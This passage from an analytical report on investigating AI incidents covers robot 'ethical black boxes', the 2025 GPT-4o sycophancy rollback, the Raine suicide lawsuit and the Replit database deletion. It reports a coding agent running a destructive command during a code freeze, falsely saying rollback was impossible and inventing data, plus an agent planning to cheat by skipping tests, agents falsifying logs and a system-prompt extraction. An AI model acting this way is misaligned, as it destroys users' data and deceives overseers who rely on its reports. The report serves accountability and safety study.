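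| Factory robot | Employer to OSHA | Eight hours for a death, 24 hours for certain serious injuries | Violations of workplace safety rules |
| Household robot | Maker, importer, distributor or seller to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, if there are signs of a dangerous defect | 24 hours | A defect that justifies a recall |
| Pavement delivery robot | No general federal duty; state and local rules vary | Varies | Often a traffic offence, if police attend |
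| Humanoid | Depends on its use | Depends on its use | Depends on its use |

The same humanoid robot could come under OSHA in a warehouse and the Consumer Product Safety Commission in a home. The FDA would regulate it only if its maker sold it for a medical purpose. At a street show, it might come under none of the three agencies. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a research survey, found few comprehensive legal or safety frameworks for humanoids and service robots and called for standard incident reporting. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

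No permanent body like the NTSB investigates accidents with hospital, factory or home robots without assigning blame. NIOSH has studied selected workplace deaths this way, but it depends on employers' cooperation. The FDA, OSHA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission are all regulators, so each might have to judge its own decisions. For example, the FDA's rules let most devices with AI onto the market without tests on patients. If the agency thoroughly investigated an injury involving such a device, it would have to consider whether that policy had contributed.

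### A recorder for every robot

Alan Winfield, a roboticist at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory in England, and his colleagues have proposed that every robot carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store timestamped records of what the robot's sensors detected, the commands sent to its motors and the main decisions made by its software. To save space, new data would overwrite the oldest. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) sets out a draft standard for the recorder, which could be a separate device or software.

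The 2020 proposal illustrates the recorder's use with a fictional accident. An elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen, and her care robot fails to raise the alarm. The recorder's data show that the robot kept losing its connection to the flat's central hub, which supplied data from the fall sensors. The robot's own sensors also gave faulty readings, almost certainly because a cleaner had been wiping them with disinfectant. Only Rose was there to hear the robot's spoken request for help with the connection, and she probably didn't understand the problem.

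The investigators link these facts in a diagram and test each link by asking whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one. They conclude that the robot did not cause the fall but failed in one of its main tasks. They recommend adding a backup connection over the mobile network, sending fault messages to an engineer instead of Rose, and no longer using disinfectant. The researchers invented both the accident and the evidence, so the example illustrates the method without testing it.

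They then staged accidents to see how real investigators would cope. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes one from February 2024, in which volunteers acted out a warehouse accident involving a powered suit that helps the wearer lift things. The wearer, "Paul", scuffled with his supervisor, who fell and hurt his back. Paul went on working alone. The suit lost power while he was lifting a box, and the box hit him in the face. Two investigators who had not seen any of this inspected the scene, interviewed the volunteers and examined the recorder's data.

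The investigators solved the second accident easily. Every reading had dropped to zero when Paul fell, which pointed to a loss of power. They could not establish whether Paul had pushed his supervisor. The recorder showed no arm movement during the scuffle, which suggested he had not. But an unplanned fault had kept it from storing data from the suit's muscle sensors, and it took readings only once a second, so it might have missed a quick shove.

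A broken recorder could also produce the zeros, so the paper goes too far in calling them "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power failure. The researchers acknowledge the ambiguity later in the paper and recommend a regular "heartbeat" signal to confirm that the robot is on and working. The investigators also had trouble understanding the data and wanted an expert on such suits and a way to play the recording back. In hindsight, they would have looked at the data before the interviews so that they could ask better questions, though they recognised that a log can mislead because it records only part of what happened. Transcripts of software agents can mislead for the same reason.

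The exercise was a friendly test, since Carl Macrae, who led the investigation, had co-written the 2020 proposal, the suit's manufacturer cooperated, and nobody stood to lose money or a job. Even so, the missing sensor data was a real failure that left the investigators unable to answer the question most likely to cause a dispute. Their four recommendations covered the machine and the workplace, including a safeguard to stop the suit from freezing under load and a minimum distance between its wearer and other workers.

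Unlike a cockpit recorder, a recorder in a home could capture a family's private life, because Winfield and his colleagues want it to store camera images and sound. Overwriting old data limits the intrusion, but someone must then secure the recording soon after an accident. The proposal therefore needs both an investigator to read the data and rules on who may read it.

In 2020 the researchers could not name anyone for a family like Rose's to call. They doubted that Britain's regulators of care homes and workplaces had the expertise, and suggested that these bodies set up robot investigation branches. They thought England's healthcare safety investigator would need one too. Each team would have an independent leader, independent experts, a manager from the place where the accident happened and an engineer from the robot's manufacturer. As at the NTSB, the manufacturer's engineer should have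 no say in the final decision on the cause.

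## ChatGPT and the death of Adam Raine, 2025

In late April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to ChatGPT and explained the fault in two blog posts. Earlier that month Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, had died by suicide after months of conversation with the chatbot. His parents have been seeking answers about his death through a lawsuit since August 2025.

### An update that flattered its users

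On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and by the next day all users had it. The new version was noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI's staff could see something was wrong. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

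OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback from users and gave little further detail. The software developer Simon Willison called it "relatively thin" but was much happier with the second account, which reminded him of a good report on a computer outage (Willison, 2025).

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. The model writes responses, OpenAI scores them using several "reward signals", and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. Each change in the update had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that the new signal, combined with the other changes, had weakened the main signal that kept flattery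 in check.

OpenAI's automated tests of the update had generally given good results, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. No test required before launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's published principles discouraged it. The company released the update anyway and later called this "the wrong call". The NTSB needed Uber's internal records to establish comparable facts about the Tempe crash.

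But readers could not check any of this, because OpenAI did not publish the test scores, the number of testers who had doubts, the weight it gave the new signal or the names of those who decided to launch. It also did not estimate how many people had received dangerous replies or say whether anyone had come to harm. It called its explanation an "early assessment", and no law required it to publish a final one.

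Outsiders could not examine the faulty model after OpenAI withdrew it. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompt and compared it with the one in use after the withdrawal. The comparison could reveal a change in the instructions but nothing about the reward signals. It could even be misleading, because OpenAI had edited the prompt as a stopgap before restoring the old model.

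OpenAI withdrew the update within five days, faster than Waymo corrected its software for school buses. But Waymo had to file a recall report with NHTSA, which later opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. OpenAI did not have to publish anything when it withdrew its update. It promised to start testing for sycophancy and to treat behavioural problems as a reason to block a launch, but no regulator was responsible for checking that it did.

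### What the Raines allege

The *First Amended Complaint*, by the Raines' lawyers at Edelson PC, makes allegations, though many of them rest on quotations from Adam's chats. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mainly for schoolwork. By late autumn he was writing about anxiety and suicidal thoughts. The lawyers allege that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help him write a farewell letter. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to notice his plans and stop him, it urged him to keep them from his family.

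Adam died on 11 April 2025. His family found the conversations when they searched his devices. As in Sophie Rottenberg's case, the chatbot's role might otherwise have stayed unknown.

The lawyers also give figures for the conversations.

| Measure | Figure alleged |
|---|---|
| Times Adam mentioned suicide | 213 |
| Times ChatGPT mentioned suicide | 1,275 |
| Messages flagged for self-harm content | 377 |
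| Messages flagged with over 50 per cent confidence | 181 |
| Messages flagged with over 90 per cent confidence | 23 |
| Flagged messages per week | 2 to 3 in December 2024, over 20 by April 2025 |
| Average daily use by March 2025 | 3.7 hours |

The first two numbers are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaved, because a chatbot that kept urging someone to call a suicide helpline would also mention suicide often. Fortune reported that, according to the parents, ChatGPT sometimes offered Adam crisis resources but often did not. Someone would have to read and sort the replies to judge its behavior.

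The flagged messages matter more, because they suggest that OpenAI could have known Adam was in danger. The lawyers say the company's systems tracked his decline in real time. But the press was already reporting the total of 377 flagged messages the day after the Raines sued, before discovery could have produced any internal records. OpenAI offers its moderation tool to outside developers, so the lawyers may have run Adam's messages through it themselves. In that case, the figures show what OpenAI could have detected, but not what its systems flagged at the time or whether any employee saw it.

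The lawyers also allege that the tool gave a risk score of zero to a photograph Adam sent hours before he died, although his earlier messages made its meaning clear. If so, the tool may have scored the photograph without using the surrounding conversation. That would be a specific fault that might be fixable, and an investigator could test for it by scoring the photograph with and without the earlier messages.

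Much of the complaint concerns OpenAI's decisions. According to the lawyers, ChatGPT was originally instructed to refuse to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI allegedly instructed the model to give users who raised the subject space to feel heard and not to end the conversation. In February 2025, it allegedly removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and instead told the model to "take extra care in risky situations". Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

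The timing alone does not establish that the new instructions caused the increase. Keeping a distressed person talking may also help, since an abrupt refusal could leave them alone with thoughts of suicide. Finding out which policy is safer would take evidence from many conversations, and OpenAI holds those records.

The lawyers overreach when they quote OpenAI's admission that GPT-4o had become "overly supportive but disingenuous" as evidence about the chatbot Adam used. OpenAI was describing the update it released on 24 April, 13 days after his death. Earlier versions may well have had the same tendency in a milder form, and OpenAI mentions earlier discussions of sycophancy in GPT-4o in its second account. Finding out whether they did would require a record of which version answered Adam on which day, and tests of those versions.

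### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death. It argued that he had been at risk for years before he used the chatbot, had got around its safety measures and had broken its terms of use, which required users under 18 to have a parent's permission. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Some of this is consistent with the parents' own evidence. Their lawyers quote a message in which Adam wrote that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That is relevant to whether ChatGPT caused his death, but it's a weak defence of the design, because safeguards against suicide exist for people who are already at risk. The NTSB could list Elaine Herzberg's own actions as a factor in the Tempe crash and still criticise Uber. A court, by contrast, has to decide whether OpenAI is liable, which gives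 each side a reason to present the cause as simpler than it was.

OpenAI had published a more useful explanation in a blog post. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* noted that the post appeared on the day the Raines sued. In it, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones, as parts of the model's safety training weakened. That might explain some of the replies Adam received after months of conversation, and why ChatGPT refused Rottenberg's request twice and then complied.

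### Discovery as an investigation

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. The Raines' lawyers can request documents from OpenAI, send it written questions and question its employees under oath, and a judge can penalise a party that refuses. This could produce much of what a safety investigator would want, including test results for the versions Adam used, moderation records and internal arguments about the launch date. When lawyers for seven other plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle similar cases, they told the court to expect "terabytes" of data and many corporate and expert witnesses.

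Judge Stephen Murphy granted that request on 3 February 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). He brought together 12 cases, including the Raines'. OpenAI had supported the request, and the Raines had opposed it. He paused all the cases until a coordinating judge took over, and until then nobody could file a motion to force the other side to disclose evidence.

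By 1 December 2026 the group had grown to 33 coordinated suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that plaintiffs' lawyers had told the court in July that the number could reach 50 or more, and that the litigation could last for years.

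Coordinating the cases may have delayed the Raines' case, but it could improve the investigation. Lawyers who can compare transcripts from dozens of cases may find a pattern that no single family could see, much as NHTSA looks for a defect across a fleet. They also need to obtain OpenAI's internal records only once.

However, the law determines which questions the lawyers pursue. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would shield the company from the strict liability that applies to defective products. A court could spend months on that dispute and learn nothing about why the model replied as it did. Hoodline (2025) reported that plaintiffs must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm and that the company could have foreseen it, which legal scholars consider unusually difficult with AI.

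Separate claims can also split up events that a safety investigator would have examined together. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. A state case centres on whether the chatbot contributed to her death, and a federal case on whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to halt that case in favour of the state one, according to Daily Journal (2026).

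Discovery can also be hard on bereaved families. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had asked the Raines for a list of everyone who attended Adam's memorial service, as well as eulogies and photographs. A company that disputes the cause of a death has some reason to ask about the person's life, but families who hear of such requests may decide not to sue.

In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed to settle the suit by Sewell Setzer's mother and several other suits on undisclosed terms. A family may have good reasons to accept a settlement, such as wanting to avoid a trial, but other families then lose the evidence that a trial could have made public.

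Even without a settlement, the most important evidence may stay secret. OpenAI gave the court Adam's full chats under seal, citing their sensitivity. A good investigator would not publish all of them either, because they contain his most private thoughts. But the public sees only the excerpts that each side's lawyers chose.

A federal judge in California allowed less secrecy in December 2026, ordering the release of the alleged Tumbler Ridge shooter's conversations with ChatGPT (The Canadian Press, 2026, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*). Families of seven people killed or injured in the February mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, had sued OpenAI for not alerting the police to the alleged shooter, and 30 people who were present later filed their own suits (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

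*Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the judge found it especially inappropriate to seal everything when the media had already published much of the material. She allowed OpenAI to withhold operational advice on weapons and some identifying details, as the plaintiffs had asked. An investigator could use the same approach for chats about suicide. But the judge set the release for 8 December, ten months after the shooting.

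Courts can order other remedies besides damages, though often only for the person who sued. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep one man's account blocked for several weeks because his former girlfriend said he was using ChatGPT to harass her (Bloomberg Government, *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*, 2026). The order changed nothing for other users whose delusions the chatbot might be reinforcing.

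The Raines have asked the court to require age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about suicide, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide*. The audits would serve some of the same purposes as NHTSA's recall queries, but to get them the family would first have to win the case or secure them in a settlement.

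### Federal and state consumer protection

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, can order companies to answer questions even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. On 11 September 2025, about two weeks after the Raines sued, it sent such orders to seven companies that offer companion chatbots, which people can use for friendship or emotional support. The companies were Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC asked how they tested and monitored their chatbots' effects on children, what they told parents, and how they made money from users' engagement.

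These orders let the FTC obtain internal information without anyone having to sue. But the FTC issued them to study the industry, not to explain any particular death. Such studies can also take years. The agency sent similar orders to social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff report in September 2024. If the chatbot study takes as long, the models it describes will be several generations old when the report comes out.

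Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, and the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia followed on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) found in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight October complaints shared lawyers and long identical passages, though each state filed in its own courts.

In the October suits, the states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents especially, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They cite conversations that encouraged violence, suicide or delusions, as well as dangerous medical advice. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and they warn about AI agents that act against their users' wishes. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents.

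A deception claim has a practical advantage over a wrongful-death claim because a state can try to prove that OpenAI made false statements about safety without having to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. Internal test results and staff warnings are central to such a claim, since they could show what the company knew when it made those statements. But focusing on what the company knew would leave much unexplained, because a company can describe a product honestly and still not understand why it fails. Nine courts working in parallel may also reach different conclusions about the same chatbot.

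OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on policies for the whole industry, Bernard and Hendrix reported.

### OpenAI's new safeguards

In September 2025 OpenAI introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to their teenager's and change the teenager's settings. In March 2026 it announced a feature that lets adults name a "trusted contact" whom ChatGPT can notify if the user may need support, according to Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Expands Mental Health Safeguards Amid Consolidated California Lawsuits* (2026).

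Parental controls help only if parents see a reason to use them. The Raines had not known about their son's conversations with ChatGPT. Charbel Habib, a father in Lebanon, told reporters that his family had never worried about the chatbot. His 15-year-old son Mathias died by suicide in April 2026, seven months after OpenAI introduced the controls. In his lawsuit, Habib alleges that ChatGPT continued to talk with Mathias after he expressed suicidal thoughts.

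In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of people who used ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it reported at the time. It also said that its latest model gave acceptable responses in 91 per cent of difficult test conversations about suicide and self-harm, up from 77 per cent for the previous version.

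These figures are valuable, and no law required OpenAI to publish them. The first gives researchers a rough idea of how many people are at risk. But OpenAI wrote the test conversations and decided which responses were acceptable. It deliberately made the tests difficult, but if real conversations went wrong at the same 9 per cent rate, a great many would be affected. Outsiders would need a sample of real conversations, with identifying details removed, to learn the actual rate.

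### Companion chatbot laws

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs through human-like conversation, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must have and publish a protocol for preventing their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue.

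From July 2027, operators must also report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They have to describe their protocols and state how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year. The reports can't include personal information.

Unlike NHTSA's crash reporting, this duty does not require operators to report deaths or describe individual conversations, so an annual total of referrals could not have alerted anyone to Adam Raine's case. A large total might mean that many users were in distress, that the chatbot was good at recognising distress, or that the company had many users. The law also does not require the most useful comparison, between the number of people who expressed suicidal thoughts and the number who received an appropriate response.

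New York has had a similar law since November 2025. It requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but operators do not have to report incidents.

### Coroners

In the United States, a coroner or medical examiner usually investigates a suicide, establishing the medical cause of death and classifying its manner, for example as an accident or a suicide. The death certificate has no category for the influence of a chatbot. The official could read the person's messages to establish intent, but would have no particular reason to ask OpenAI how its model produced the replies.

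Coroners in England and Wales have a wider role. An inquest must establish how someone died, but the law bars the coroner from deciding civil liability or any named person's criminal liability, which makes it similar to a no-blame investigation. If the evidence reveals a risk of further deaths, the coroner must send a report to whoever could reduce that risk, and the recipient has 56 days to reply. Like the NTSB, the coroner cannot force anyone to act on the report.

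The 2022 inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, applied this process to technology companies. Representatives of Meta and Pinterest gave evidence in person, and the coroner found that online material about self-harm had contributed to her death "in a more than minimal way". He then sent a report to the government and several companies, recommending, among other things, that they consider separate platforms for children and adults. The inquest ended almost five years after she died, partly because it took a long time to get material from the companies. That material was simpler to examine than a chatbot's output, because people had written the posts Molly saw and the court could look at them. A coroner investigating a death like Adam's could also read the transcript, but would need engineers to explain why the model wrote what it did.

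## The Replit database deletion, 2025

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a customer's live database on Replit, a platform where people build software by describing what they want in plain language. The customer posted about it as it happened, the company admitted the failure within days, and the customer's data was recovered, but the public still cannot tell why the agent did it. The cause ought to be easier to find than in the ChatGPT cases, where lawyers have to argue about whether a chatbot's words led to a death, because an AI agent can do damage directly.

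### What the customer and the company disclosed

Jason Lemkin, an investor and founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was using Replit to build an app around a database of business contacts. At first he liked it so much that he spent $607.70 on top of his $25 monthly plan in three and a half days, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). Then he complained that Replit's agent was covering up bugs with invented data and reports. On 18 July he posted on X that it had deleted the entire database during a "code freeze", when he had told it to change nothing.

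The database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. Lemkin published screenshots in which the agent wrote that it had run a command without permission. It told him he could not recover the data because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and on 19 July he reported that it had worked. Replit's public documentation, which The Stack quoted, already stated that a rollback reversed database changes.

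Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied on 20 July, confirming that the agent had deleted live data and calling this "unacceptable". TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* reports that he said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents. That would help to explain its wrong advice about recovery. NDTV reported that he promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

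Replit's main remedy was to separate the development database, which programmers use to try things out, from the production database, which holds the live data. Customers could already do this but had to set it up themselves, a company spokesperson said in The Cyber Express' *Replit AI Agent Deletes Codebase and Lies About It* (2025). SaaStr admitted that its team had never considered that the two were a single database.

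This was a good remedy, and Replit could adopt it without knowing why the agent had misbehaved. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving agents, cites several researchers who want developers to treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce limits in the surrounding system. Lemkin's code freeze was only an instruction in a chat. On 20 July he wrote that Replit had no way to enforce one, and the agent broke the freeze again seconds later.

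But Replit could fix only its own platform. In March 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, deleted 2.5 years of a website owner's data, including backups, during a server migration, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026). The next month, another coding agent wiped the production database and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, and the company's customers lost reservations, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). When NHTSA finds a defect in one carmaker's vehicles, it can ask whether other carmakers' vehicles share it, but no agency had that job for coding agents.

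Replit's follow-up post, *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding*, described new safety features. The company does not appear to have published the postmortem.

### Conflicting accounts

Without a postmortem, the public has to rely on posts and press reports that disagree about basic facts. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery. The machine-written explanation in the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) wrongly refers to "permanent data loss".

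Lemkin said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr's account links the warnings to the code freeze, but The Register quotes him mentioning them after describing a database of 4,000 fictional people. The OECD's entry states that the agent invented data to cover up the deletion. But Lemkin had complained about invented data before he reported the deletion, so at least some of it cannot have been a cover-up.

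The cause is uncertain. In its first message, quoted in Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent wrote that the database "now" appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last login. The agent later wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing an empty database and run a command called "db:push", according to 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Programmers usually give that name to a command that applies changes to a database's structure.

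If the database was already empty when the agent ran that command, something else had emptied it, possibly an earlier command. A faulty query might instead have made a full database look empty, and the agent then wiped it while trying to repair it. A timestamped log of the commands and the database's responses would probably show quickly which happened.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

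*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* offers a way to organise such an inquiry. It draws on aviation, where investigators look behind a pilot's mistake for problems in supervision and the organisation. The paper sorts the causes of an agent's failure into three groups.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the data, feedback and methods used to train it, its system prompt, and its scaffolding (the software that passes text between the model, the user and the tools). For example, Replit's agent had no access to the company's documentation on rollbacks, and its scaffolding did not block changes during a freeze.

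Contextual factors are specific to the task: what the user asked for, which tools the agent had and what information it received. Lemkin's agent had more access than it needed, because it could change live data while working on an unfinished app. The empty query results are another contextual factor.

Cognitive errors are the causes closest to the harm. An agent may overlook something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a sound plan incorrectly. These terms describe visible flaws in behaviour and do not imply that an agent thinks like a person.

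In Lemkin's case, each of these errors would need a different fix. The freeze instruction might have dropped out of the text the model was processing after many hours of work, in which case the scaffolding should keep reinserting it. The agent might have mistaken a failed query for an empty database, which clearer error messages could prevent. It might also have registered the freeze but tried to repair the database anyway, or run a command that did more than it had planned. Requiring a person to approve destructive commands would guard against these last two errors.

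The groups overlap. For example, the shared database was both a flaw in Replit's design and part of the setting in which the agent worked. The researchers advise using whichever label helps to find a remedy, which is sensible because arguing about labels does little to help an investigation.

### The evidence

The researchers want three kinds of evidence to test these explanations: activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. A first report should include the exact versions of the model and the system, basic facts about the tools, and logs with sensitive parts removed. The company should keep the complete records and give them to investigators on request.

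The table applies their list to the Replit case, based on the published accounts. The last column shows who, by inference, would have had the full record in July 2025, though they may not have kept it.

| Kind of evidence | Item | Public? | Who would have the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Lemkin's instructions, including the freeze | Partly, in his posts | Lemkin and Replit |
| Activity logs | The agent's replies | Partly, in screenshots | Lemkin and Replit |
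| Activity logs | The model's reasoning before the deletion | No | Replit or the model's developer |
| Activity logs | Commands, results and times | One command, named by the agent | Replit |
| Activity logs | System prompt | No | Replit |
| System documentation and access | Exact model version and settings | No | Replit and the model's developer |
| System documentation and access | Scaffolding code and its change log | Only a description of the fixes | Replit |
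| System documentation and access | A working copy of the system as it was | No | Replit and the model's developer |
| Tool information | Which database the agent could change | Yes | Replit |
| Tool information | What a rollback could restore | Yes, in Replit's documentation | Replit |
| Tool information | Database contents before and after | Only the number of records | Replit, and Lemkin if he made a copy |
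| Tool information | Errors the database returned | No | Replit |

The public material explains why the agent was able to delete live data, but Replit would hold most of the evidence about why it did so. In Tempe, investigators could at least check Uber's figures for the car's movements against Volvo's separate recording.

Even a complete log may not identify who acted. If an agent works through its user's account, the database may record the agent's commands under the user's name. The log must also be stored where the agent cannot edit it, because agents can falsify records. This danger matters more in the Hugging Face breach.

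### Why the agent's confession is weak evidence

News reports emphasised the agent's confession, especially its claim that it had panicked. Language models generate such explanations the same way they generate other text, by continuing the conversation. A model cannot look up the computation that led to an earlier command, so it has to write a plausible story from the transcript, if that is still available, as an engineer could.

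Lemkin also berated the agent and asked it to write a grovelling letter of apology to Replit's support team, according to the software engineer Sean Goedecke in *Do not yell at the language model*. Tom's Hardware reported that when the agent was asked to score the severity of what it had done, it gave itself 95 out of 100. A model trained to satisfy users will probably confess under that sort of questioning, whether or not the confession is accurate.

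A model may also describe its own abilities differently each time someone asks the same question, as Creative Collaboration's *Why it's a mistake to ask chatbots about their mistakes* (2025) explains. The agent's false claim about rollbacks nearly persuaded Lemkin that the data was gone. He told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim in future.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence, because nobody has yet asked it to account for a failure. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites a test in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping software tests. But a model's written reasoning does not always match what produces its actions, and training that penalises a model for writing about cheating can lead it to keep cheating without writing about it.

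The log of commands is more reliable than either. An investigator should treat an agent's explanation like the operator's account in Tempe, as a lead to check against the records.

### Rerunning the failure

Investigators might try to repeat the failure by giving the agent the same task. This often won't work, because a model normally generates each piece of text partly at random. An agent's task may involve hundreds of such steps, and a small difference early on can lead it to run different commands. The database and other tools would also have to be in the same state as before.

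A run without a failure therefore proves little. Suppose an agent deletes a database in one of every 100 runs of a task. An investigator who repeats the task 20 times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no deletion, and would need about 300 runs to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

With enough runs, an investigator can learn what makes the failure more or less likely, as well as whether it was possible. They could give the agent the rollback documentation in half of the runs, or repeat the freeze instruction before every command, and count how often it still deleted data. Volvo's simulations of the Tempe crash were similar.

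These tests are informative only if the investigator has the version of the agent that failed. Replit changed its agent's access to documents and databases soon after the deletion, so a test on the current platform would examine a different system. BestHub's *When AI Coding Goes Rogue* names the model as Claude 4 Sonnet, but it is a weak source that dates the deletion to 19 July, a day after Lemkin posted about it. Even if that is the right model, an investigator would also need the system prompt, the scaffolding, and settings such as the one that controls randomness.

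Investigators who know the exact version can also group failures that share a cause, as NHTSA does with cars that run the same driving system. Someone investigating Replit would want to know which other customers used the same version of the agent, and whether any of them lost data without posting about it.

For that reason, developers should keep old versions of their models after withdrawing them from sale. Storing a copy is cheap compared with training the model. Running it for outsiders takes more work, and developers worry about theft, so the researchers suggest letting investigators use the old model on the developer's premises or through a restricted connection.

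### Privacy and how long to keep logs

The strongest objection to keeping complete logs is privacy. An agent's log can contain a customer's passwords, business plans and emails, as well as data about people who never used the agent, such as the executives in Lemkin's database. The longer a company keeps its logs, the more data a hacker could steal or the company could use for another purpose. Companies also fear that detailed records will be used against them in court.

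Developers already limit the records they keep. In 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers "zero data retention", under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. If such a customer's agent fails, the model's developer may have no log for an investigator to examine, though the customer may have its own.

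*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes a compromise in which companies would keep complete logs for a short default period and extend it when someone reports an incident. They would keep logs for longer where an agent handles money, uses people's accounts or does other risky work, and would replace users' names with anonymous identifiers. Published reports would leave out the sensitive parts, which only investigators would see. The paper also suggests strict conditions for keeping no logs at all.

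Keeping conversations for thirty days would have been long enough for Lemkin, who noticed the deletion almost at once, but too short for a customer whose agent corrupted a few records a week, since the customer might not notice for months. A company could reduce this problem by keeping a minimal record for longer than the conversations, listing the model version, the time and type of each command, and whether it succeeded. That record would show when the damage began and which other customers to warn, though not why the agent acted as it did.

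Automated searches could also reduce the number of people who read private logs. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) describes "scanners", programs that look for patterns in logs while an agent is working or afterwards. Replit could use one to search all its customers' logs for mass deletions, and staff would open only the logs it flagged. The company would still have to store the logs, so the risk of theft would remain.

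Customers can also lose evidence while repairing the damage. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling an app back to an earlier checkpoint also rolls back the conversation with the agent. The customer can move forward again, but after they make new changes, the later checkpoints are on a separate branch of the project's history. For production databases, Replit's *Data recovery* lists only seven days of history on the Core plan. A customer in Lemkin's position should therefore export the conversation and copy the damaged database before restoring anything.

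## The breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, 2026

Replit does not appear to have let any outsider read the full log of the agent that deleted Jason Lemkin's database. OpenAI was more open about a worse failure a year later. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it let three outside researchers read more than 1,000 transcripts. But the researchers could answer only the questions that OpenAI had agreed to, and state and federal authorities have since begun asking other questions.

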